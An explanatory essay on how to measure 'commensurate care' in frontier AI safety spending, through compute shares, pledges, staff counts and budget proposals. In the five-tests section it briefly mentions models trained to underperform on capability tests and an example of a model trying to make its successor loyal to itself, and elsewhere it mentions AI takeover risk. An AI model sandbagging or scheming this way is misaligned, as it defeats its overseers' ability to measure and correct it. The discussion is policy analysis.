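# What would count as commensurate care for frontier AI

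## What "commensurate care" leaves unspecified

The *Asilomar AI Principles* are 23 short statements on how people should develop artificial intelligence. AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers worked them out in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Principle 20 states that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should therefore plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources". Principle 21 covers AI risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones (an existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its whole future), which "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

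Commensurate care is precaution in proportion to what is at stake. Hardly anyone objects to that, but it is hard to apply to a particular company in a particular year, because neither principle specifies an amount of care, a unit for measuring it or a method for calculating it. Both lack a yardstick, meaning any rule for deciding how much care is enough. This gap matters most for developers, the companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

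The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists among the signers of the principles Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jeff Dean, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Elon Musk. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018 in resolution ACR 215, but the Institute conceded that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". A later resolution of support, the State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), reports 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others as signers.

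The drafting process helps to explain both the broad support and the lack of a number. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that small groups rewrote the draft principles, sometimes into several competing versions. The organisers then polled all participants on each version, and every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of them. This procedure favours wording that few people object to, so a clause setting aside a tenth of every research budget would probably have been rejected.

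### Reading the two principles closely

Principles 20 and 21 set different standards. Principle 20 ties care to the size of a change that "could" happen, however unlikely it is. Principle 21 ties it to "expected impact", which in its technical sense means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, care should match $10 trillion under principle 20 and $10 billion under principle 21. A reader who takes "expected" in its everyday sense, as what will probably happen, could conclude that this disaster has no expected impact at all.

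The principle also doesn't specify who owes the care, which could be the developer, the government or both. Care is harder to measure than resources because it is a way of working, and a company can spend a lot of money carelessly. Other principles are no more definite. Principle 2 calls for investment in AI to be accompanied by "funding for research" on beneficial use, without giving an amount, and principle 22 calls for "strict" control of systems that improve themselves, without defining the term.

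Some researchers noticed the problem within weeks. Conn (2017) asked several of them about principle 20 in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, replied that "you could put any society-changing technology in place of advanced AI", such as the steam engine or fire, and the sentence would still hold. He thought this meant the principle gave AI no standard of its own, not that it was false. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy called it "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI. Taken literally, that removes proportion from the principle, because if no amount of care is too much, a developer can never find out that it has done enough.

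Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make a political version of the complaint, arguing that the Asilomar process, built on an invitation-only meeting, strengthened industry's hold on AI governance, and that the principles sidestep "what constitutes a risk or benefit (and for whom)". Their detailed examples come from other principles on the list, but the objection fits principle 21 well, because nobody can calculate an expected impact before deciding whose losses count. If the drafters don't specify how much care is required, the company that has to pay for it usually decides.

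On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The letter quotes principle 20 and continues: "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening". But principle 20 doesn't specify a level. A developer that disagreed could have cited its safety team as evidence that it was planning and managing with enough care, and nothing in the principle would have settled the dispute.

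The letter does suggest several possible standards. On spending, it calls for "robust public funding" for safety research. On proportion, it calls for confidence in a system's safety to grow with the size of the system's potential effects. On results, it calls for shared protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". As legal precedent for that last phrase, it cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker requirement, which a car can meet while still being far from safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

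### What a developer has to spend

Much of the argument about care is about compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a frontier developer's compute among three uses. The first is serving customers through inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. (Developers also run inference internally, such as when their engineers use coding agents.) The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The third is safety research, which makes models less likely to cause serious harm. All three draw on the same chips, so even a company with plenty of cash gives up some revenue or capability progress when it uses chips for safety research.

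Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, used press reports to estimate the 2025 spending of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its estimate was about $9.7 billion in total, including about $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for inference. The breakdown does not list safety research separately.

Where a separate figure for safety exists, it means little without the total it is a share of. Gan's model starts with a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. That developer could truthfully report its safety share as 5 percent, counting all compute, or about 9 percent, counting only research compute.

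The boundary around safety research is just as movable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories and have an auditor check the result. In their sample disclosure, 4 percent of compute goes to research with little or no effect on capabilities, and another 4 percent runs classifiers that watch customers' requests for misuse. Counting the classifiers as safety work doubles the safety share without changing the work itself. Larsen and Dean admit that capability work is hard to define crisply, so they treat work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety.

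### Inputs, proportion and outcomes

Two developers could each claim that their care is commensurate with the risk. One might point out that it spent $1 billion on safety research last year, twice as much as the year before. The other might have spent $50 million and point out that it has never had a serious accident. Neither would be lying, and principle 20 gives no grounds for preferring one claim to the other.

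Both claims are also weak. The first developer's models may have become three times as dangerous while its budget doubled, or the money may have gone to projects that did not reduce the danger. The second developer may have been lucky. If its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe were 10 percent, it would still have about a 73 percent chance of getting through three years without one.

The first developer is using an input yardstick, which measures the money, staff or compute a company puts in. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then was an input promise. Inputs are comparatively easy to count, and a developer controls them directly. But they only measure effort, and showing that the effort improves safety requires other evidence.

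A proportion yardstick compares spending with expected loss. Suppose a $400 million programme would halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm. It would cut expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million, so it is worth its cost. A second programme at the same price that halved the remaining risk would prevent only $250 million of expected loss, so the developer should turn it down. Of the three yardsticks, this is the closest to the literal wording of principle 21, and unlike "impossible to over-prepare", it gives a stopping point. But it requires a probability that nobody has observed and a monetary value for deaths. For deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in the United States.

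If care is measured by outcomes, the amount a developer spends doesn't matter. Care then depends on how small the remaining risk is and how well the developer has shown that it is small. The developer with the clean record falls short on the second requirement, because a run of good years is weak evidence about rare disasters. Engineers call justified confidence that the risk is small "assurance". One way to provide it is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use.

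### Five tests for a yardstick

The obvious test of a measure of care is whether it tracks risk. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, recommends minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. It acknowledges that such rules are "imperfect proxies" for the real goal of lowering risk, and would prefer a direct limit on risk if regulators could run one competently.

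That condition raises the question of whether outsiders can make the measurement. If only the developer can check a standard, everyone else has to trust the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic conceded that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI laboratories, and its page *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that would help. Auditors can count chip-hours, but a probability of catastrophe rests on the judgement of whoever estimates it. Measures that track risk more closely therefore tend to be harder for outsiders to check.

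The measure should also be hard to game, because a company that needs a certain number to proceed has reason to reach it in the easiest way. If the measure is the share of compute spent on safety, the easiest way is to relabel capability work as safety work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, which would leave plenty to relabel. If regulators measure capabilities, a developer could train its models to underperform on the tests. If they rely on risk estimates, it could pressure the assessors. Any measure can be gamed to some extent, so a good one makes cheating difficult and likely to be detected.

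Yardsticks for care also differ in how well they tell a developer what to do next. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. If the company already meets its compute quota, the quota requires nothing more of it. A limit on risk would give it a strong reason to withdraw the model until it had a fix. Even a budget rule gives a finance department something to act on, but "commensurate care" by itself doesn't tell anyone what to do.

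The last question is whether developers would keep to a standard of care under competition. Care takes money and time, so a careful developer may lose ground to a less careful one. Asilomar principle 5 addresses this risk by asking teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's regulatory filing for a public share sale to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself but will slow its development only if the whole industry does the same. If a company that advertises its concern for safety takes that position, a standard that relies on one firm's goodwill looks fragile. The standard would need to be backed by law or by an agreement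 among rivals, or to take little enough money and time that a single firm could bear it alone.

### The dispute over how large the effects will be

Even a yardstick for care that passed all five tests would have to be set against the size of the stakes, and informed people disagree about that by orders of magnitude. Principle 20 treats the stakes as very high, speaking of a change in the history of life. At the time of the conference, Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, worried that talk of superhuman AI was distracting people from job loss and from terrorists misusing the technology.

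The best-developed case for slower effects comes from researchers who take the technology seriously. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed societies, but people stayed in charge of them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that staying in charge of AI does not require drastic policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

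The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the 2025 essay and rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. In its August 2026 proposals, the group used an illustrative 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if developers go at full speed from automating software engineering to building AI that outperforms the best human experts.

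Principle 21 gives very different answers depending on which of these beliefs is applied. Suppose both sides agreed that losing control of AI would cost $100 trillion. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent would calculate an expected loss of $10 trillion, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 would calculate $10 billion. Both could follow the principle exactly, and one could end up with a safety budget a thousand times the other's.

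What commensurate care requires depends largely on whether people will have time to notice mistakes and correct them. If AI's effects spread only as fast as institutions like hospitals and ministries adopt it, developers can learn from small accidents and add precautions as the evidence comes in. If AI systems take over AI research and capabilities leap within months, most of the care has to come beforehand. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. Both reports can be true, since Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended ones.

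The two camps also disagree about where the care should go. Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment, which means making a model's aims match what people intend, as only one part of a broad set of defences. They call resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected part. A hospital that hardens its computers against AI-assisted attacks is taking the kind of precaution they want more of, but its spending would not appear in any developer's safety share.

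## Compute shares at two companies: OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's measurement

A safety share, the part of a stated total that goes to safety, is the simplest measure of care because it is a single percentage. OpenAI promised a safety share of 20 percent of compute in 2023, and Anthropic measured one of 6 percent in 2026. The totals behind these figures differ so much that Anthropic's 6 percent may be a larger fraction of its chips than OpenAI's 20 percent was of its own.

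### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for the work.

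OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". To build it, the team would train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the answers. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the models. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether it could detect them. The team could not have done this work without a lot of chips, because it required training and running models many times.

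### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

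Kahn reports that OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter and that the team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra chips, which the company called flex compute. According to the sources, senior executives routinely rejected the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. On the first account, office politics kept OpenAI from honoring a real commitment, but if the other source is right,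 OpenAI may never have budgeted for its promise.

All these people spoke anonymously, fearing for their jobs or their shares in the company, and none of them produced allocation records. But Leike made a similar complaint in public, writing after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". That is close to the Asilomar wording, and neither includes an amount.

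In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in their New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent.

### OpenAI's later reading of the pledge

In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI answered that it had promised to devote at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over several years, and that it was keeping the promise. It said the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team.

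The original text partly supports this. In July 2023 OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also said it expected many teams to contribute, so a strict reader could accept that chips used by other teams counted towards the 20 percent.

But the purpose had also changed, and on this point the original text counts against the company. The 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment, meaning the control of systems far beyond human ability. The announcement described safety work on current models like ChatGPT as separate work OpenAI was already doing. The letter to the senators used the broader term "AI safety". Under that wording, compute spent on stopping a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions could count towards the 20 percent, and OpenAI would have been doing much of that work anyway.

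The senators had also misread the pledge. They asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, as if the share applied to everything the company owned or rented. In its answer, OpenAI referred only to compute it "had secured" but did not point out the difference, which is large.

### Why nobody could check the promise

According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20 percent. The company could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year for four years. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the last year.

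A hypothetical example shows how much these differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, where a unit is a fixed amount of processing capacity running for a year, and its fleet of chips then doubled every year. It would have had 100 units to use in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 in all.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
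|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the whole fleet, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 stock, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2 percent of the 2023 stock for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

The senators' reading would give safety fifteen times as much compute as the least generous readings. Even people who understood that the pledge covered only the 2023 stock differed by a factor of four, between "20 percent each year" and "5 percent a year." All of these readings loosely fit the phrase "20 percent."

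Doubling every year is an assumption, but it probably doesn't overstate the growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier, so its fleet was growing faster than the world's supply. Gan reports that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. A fleet that grew that fast would be sixteen times its original size after two years, and a fifth of the original fleet would then be 1.25 percent of the total.

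The reports about the team rule out some readings of the pledge but not others. If Kahn's sources are right, the team did not get 20 units in its first year, but it could still have received 5. The New Yorker's figure would rule out 5 as well, because even if it meant 2 percent of a fleet that had nearly doubled by May 2024, the team would have had less than 4 units. But 1 to 2 percent is what the team would get in the early years of the back-loaded schedule in the last row. The four years run until July 2027, so on that reading OpenAI has not yet missed its deadline.

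OpenAI's defence is therefore hard to refute but not very reassuring. The company refused chips to the team it had called its main bet and then disbanded it, which was plainly not what most readers thought the announcement promised. Whether OpenAI broke the literal promise depends on a schedule, a definition of safety work and a starting amount, none of which the announcement gave. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because developers sign contracts for chips long before the chips are running, and a company could count those contracts or leave them out.

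Even with better record-keeping, the pledge would have had another weakness, because its amount was fixed in 2023 while OpenAI's fleet grew and its models became more capable. In the example, 20 units a year is a fifth of the fleet at the start and 2.5 percent in the fourth year. If the danger rises with capability, a fixed amount of safety compute covers less of it every year. To keep care in proportion to the stakes, OpenAI would have had to pledge a share of its current fleet each year.

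### Anthropic's 6 percent

In an analysis published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company did not attach a pledge to the figure.

Anthropic's figure is much better specified than OpenAI's. It is a share of a named total between exact dates, so someone with access to the company's records could repeat the calculation. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data, much like that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor this measure among others. Until they report, the 6 percent is the company's own estimate. It is not a flattering one, and a developer that wanted to impress the public could have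 found a way to report a higher number.

Safety's share of research compute in a single week depends on which large training runs are under way. Suppose safety research uses 6 of the 100 units of compute that go to research each week. If the company starts a training run that needs another 50 units, the safety share falls to 4 percent. If instead a run that used 40 of the original 100 units ends, and its chips stand idle or serve customers, the share rises to 10 percent. The amount of safety research would be the same in all three weeks. A yearly average or a series of weekly figures would reduce this distortion.

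The share also depends on what a company counts as safety. If another 6 percent of research compute went to projects that make models both safer and more capable, the company could honestly report a share of either 6 or 12 percent for the same week.

Anthropic attached a different caveat to its measurements. It expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing the frontier, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. That suggests the company would choose a different allocation if its rivals slowed down too. The 6 percent is then evidence of what a developer that advertises its concern for safety allocates under competition, but little evidence of what the company thinks the risk deserves.

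### Changing the total

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research and development compute, while people who quote OpenAI's 20 percent usually have all compute in mind. Converting one kind of share into the other takes a single multiplication:

safety share of all compute = safety share of research compute × research share of all compute

The second factor has to come from the company's accounts, in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan reads the accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73 percent was research and development, safety's share of all compute was 0.06 × 0.73, or about 4.4 percent.

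The calculation assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute in every use and that the July week was typical of the period in the accounts. It also counts everything outside paying customers as research and development, which is surely too generous, since some of those chips serve Anthropic's own staff in other work. If research and development took half of all compute, the safety share would be 3 percent. The estimate could also be too low, because 73 percent is a minimum. With 85 percent of compute in research, the safety share would be 5.1 percent, and it could reach 6 percent only if all of Anthropic's compute went to research. Gan also gives a looser limit for customers of up to 38 percent of spending, which would leave at least 62 percent for everything else and lower the estimate to 3.7 percent. A fair estimate seems to be somewhere between 3 and 5 percent.

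The fourth year of OpenAI's pledge began in July 2026, the month of Anthropic's measurement. In the invented example, if OpenAI gave safety a full 20 percent of its 2023 compute every year, it would by then be using 2.5 percent of its fleet for safety. Anthropic had made no such pledge, but its share would be higher, at 4.4 percent.

Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure happens to give nearly the same pair of numbers. Their example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for research that hardly affects capabilities, and 19 percent to serve customers, while 7 percent sits idle. If all of the 4 percent is safety research, it makes up 5.9 percent of research compute and 4.3 percent of all compute in use.

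A company can therefore raise its safety share without reallocating any compute, by counting less of its other work as research. Suppose the example company reclassified half its capability work from research to product development. Its safety share of research compute would rise from 5.9 to 11 percent. An auditor who checked only the safety projects would miss the change.

Safety's share of research compute is the more useful measure for judging whether safety research is keeping up with capability research, provided the company cannot later change what it counts as research. It shows how a developer divides its effort between making models stronger and making them safer, and it stays the same when the company signs up more customers. Safety's share of all compute falls as the company gains customers, but it shows how much of a developer's scarcest resource goes to safety.

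Safety compute is an even smaller share of Anthropic's total spending. Applying the July 2026 share to the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimated for the company's training compute in 2025 gives roughly $250 million for safety compute, or 2.5 percent of the company's total spending that year. This excludes the salaries of safety researchers, which would have to be added before comparing the figure with a proposed share of research budgets, such as the call for a third.

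### Measuring the other developers from outside

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a developer has more easily than how the developer uses it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably still used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its figure for OpenAI combines research, training and inference, so it can serve as the denominator for a compute share but doesn't show how much went to any one use.

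Publications are easier to count than chip-hours. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts only in 2023. A language model, Gemini-Flash-3, used each title to assign probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then classified each item as safety or not safety and fitted a curve for each company to estimate the probability that a new publication was about safety at any given time.

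The method can compare companies that disclose nothing about their chips, but the result is a poor substitute for a compute share. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their best capability methods secret and much less reason to hide safety findings, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their work. A short study run on a few chips also counts as much as one that took a month on thousands. The comparison between companies is unreliable too, because DeepMind's list contains papers while the other two contain blog posts, and according to the analysis, readers should discount that difference.

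### Safety work that needs few chips

Much safety research doesn't depend on chips the way training a frontier model does, so a low compute share isn't necessarily damning. A researcher who looks for holes in a safety case, or designs a test for deception, mostly needs time and colleagues. A company could double its safety staff and hardly change its compute share.

Even experiments can be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They used about $18,000 of compute over 800 combined hours and closed 97 percent of the task's performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. The rough $250 million worked out above would pay for more than 13,000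 projects of that size. With budgets like these, safety research could run short of good questions, or of people to check the answers, before it ran short of chips.

Gan's model contains an assumption about this. Half of what a developer learns about safety at the starting share of 5 percent needs no compute of its own, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The speed of learning, relative to its speed at 5 percent, is then

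y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

where s is the safety share of all compute. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and cutting it to 2.5 percent slows learning by about 15 percent. Gan chose the formula for illustration and did not measure it, so it cannot settle how much chips matter. It does show that a developer could have a share twice as large as another's and learn only slightly faster.

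The Superalignment team, however, is the best evidence that a small compute allocation can limit safety research. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. The team was trying to build an automated researcher, and a small allocation was a real obstacle to that goal.

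The Claude experiment suggests the same thing, although it cost little, because it used chips for work that people would otherwise have done. If AI systems take over more of safety research, as OpenAI planned in 2023, a developer's compute share will measure its effort better than it does now, and a low share will be harder to excuse.

For now, refused requests are more informative than the percentage of compute spent on safety. A developer that spends 4 percent and grants every reasonable request from its safety researchers may be short of ideas or staff, and more chips would not help it much. One that spends the same share but refuses reasonable requests has chosen to leave safety work undone. Developers could publish how much compute their safety teams requested and received. Researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking, which would distort the figures, but at OpenAI they would have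 revealed the problem months before the team broke up.

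## The proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

The best-known proposal for a safety share is measured in money rather than chips. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. A first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, came out in October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Science* published the revised version in May 2024. Twenty-five people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have each won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

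Bengio and colleagues call society's response to AI "incommensurate" with how fast the technology might advance, and they offer their plan as "a more commensurate preparation". They propose spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, whereas the Asilomar drafters gave no figure for how much effort would be commensurate.

### What the third would pay for

The money would go to nine areas of research. Some are what most people in the field would call safety research, such as understanding how models work internally, testing them for dangerous capabilities and checking whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. Others are broader. One covers reducing bias and incorporating the values of the many populations AI will affect, and another covers resilience, including tools to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks and influence campaigns.

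This breadth makes the one-third proposal less demanding than it looks. A company could count its work on fairness and cyber defence, neither of which would appear in a narrow count of research on keeping control of AI. Anthropic's 6 percent and the proposed 33 percent may therefore cover different kinds of work.

Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but they don't say how they assume the rest is divided. If all of it went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities, which is comparable only in a loose sense. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as turning models into products.

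### Where the fraction came from

Bengio and Hinton had suggested larger amounts a few months earlier. In May 2023 Hinton tweeted that people should continue to develop AI but "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe", as Fortune (2023) reported. In July Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that the world should spend "at least as much as we are collectively globally investing" in making AI more capable, according to the hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). His longer statement for the same hearing, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), gives no ratio but compares the needed investment to the space programme and nuclear technology.

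Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, noted the change from a one-to-one ratio to a third when the paper came out. The third applies to each company's own budget, whereas Bengio's Senate figure was for the whole world. Under the Senate figure, governments could have paid for much of the safety research while companies went on spending mostly on capabilities.

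Neither figure rests on a calculation. Bengio and colleagues introduce the one-third figure with the words "given the stakes", and the only source they cite for it is a 2021 agenda of open research problems. They don't estimate how much each extra dollar of research lowers the risk, which they would need to derive a fraction. They argue that more research may make progress because these problems have had little work, but they admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. Their argument is a good one for spending more than companies do now, but it would support a fifth or a half just as well.

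Hinton also treated the number as rough in later remarks. In June 2024 he said companies should spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In 2025 he suggested "like a third" of computing power, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. By then he was talking about computing power instead of budgets, and about a narrower purpose.

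### Later statements and the lack of adopters

The one-third figure soon appeared in a second document. In October 2023 Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In a statement published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the group called on leading developers to promise to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The group also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

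This version is stricter because it leaves out ethical use and calls for a commitment. But several of its signatories, including all four conveners, had also signed the paper, so it is not independent support for the one-third figure.

The dialogues later turned to other demands. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, urges states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research on verifying safety claims. Zhang said afterwards, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements in making policy. That may be true of the statements in general, but no government is known to have adopted the proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety.

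No major developer has publicly adopted it either. CBS News asked the AI companies Hinton had criticised how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. Anthropic has since reported devoting 6 percent of its research compute to safety, less than a fifth of what Hinton had asked for. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that he doubted companies would choose safety over profits, and said that only governments were powerful enough to slow them down.

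### Counting safety staff

Since companies don't publish their safety budgets, outsiders often count safety staff instead. The best-known recent count is by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that everyone working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

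Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. Counting only teams that do technical safety research full-time, and guessing their size from what they publish, gives rough 2025 estimates of 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. The OpenAI estimate is less than a tenth of Olson's figure. A few months of hiring can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from the definition. An engineer who trains filters against misuse or a policy specialist who writes rules for a chatbot may well have a safety job without doing safety research. Estimates from publications also miss people whose work stays inside the company.

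Growth in total staff can also distort the share who work on safety. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 500 salespeople, that share falls from 5 to 4 percent, although the number of safety staff hasn't changed. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles grew from 17 to 31 percent of job openings at Anthropic over a year, and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Safety staff as a share of research staff would be a better measure, but outsiders can rarely tell who belongs to research.

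Outsiders may also soon be unable to tell who works on safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left. Safety specialists who work beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate team would. But after a merger like this, a company can describe nearly everyone in research as working partly on safety, and nobody outside can check.

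Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of whether a frontier developer spends a third of its AI research budget on safety, because much of its money goes on chips. A safety researcher with few chips costs far less than a capability researcher with thousands, so 3.4 percent of the staff could be using well under 3.4 percent of the research budget.

### Counting safety papers

Bengio and colleagues use a different measure to show how neglected the field is, reporting that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They take the range from two sources, one of them a 2022 study of clusters of papers in three areas of AI safety. One would expect a threefold range, since a paper on making image recognition more reliable, for example, could count as safety or as ordinary engineering.

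The figure covers AI research everywhere, including papers on reading X-rays and forecasting electricity demand that have nothing to do with frontier models. It can't be compared with counts of the developers' publications, like the analysis of titles from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described earlier. Those counts leave out universities, and they overrepresent safety work because the developers are secretive about their capability methods.

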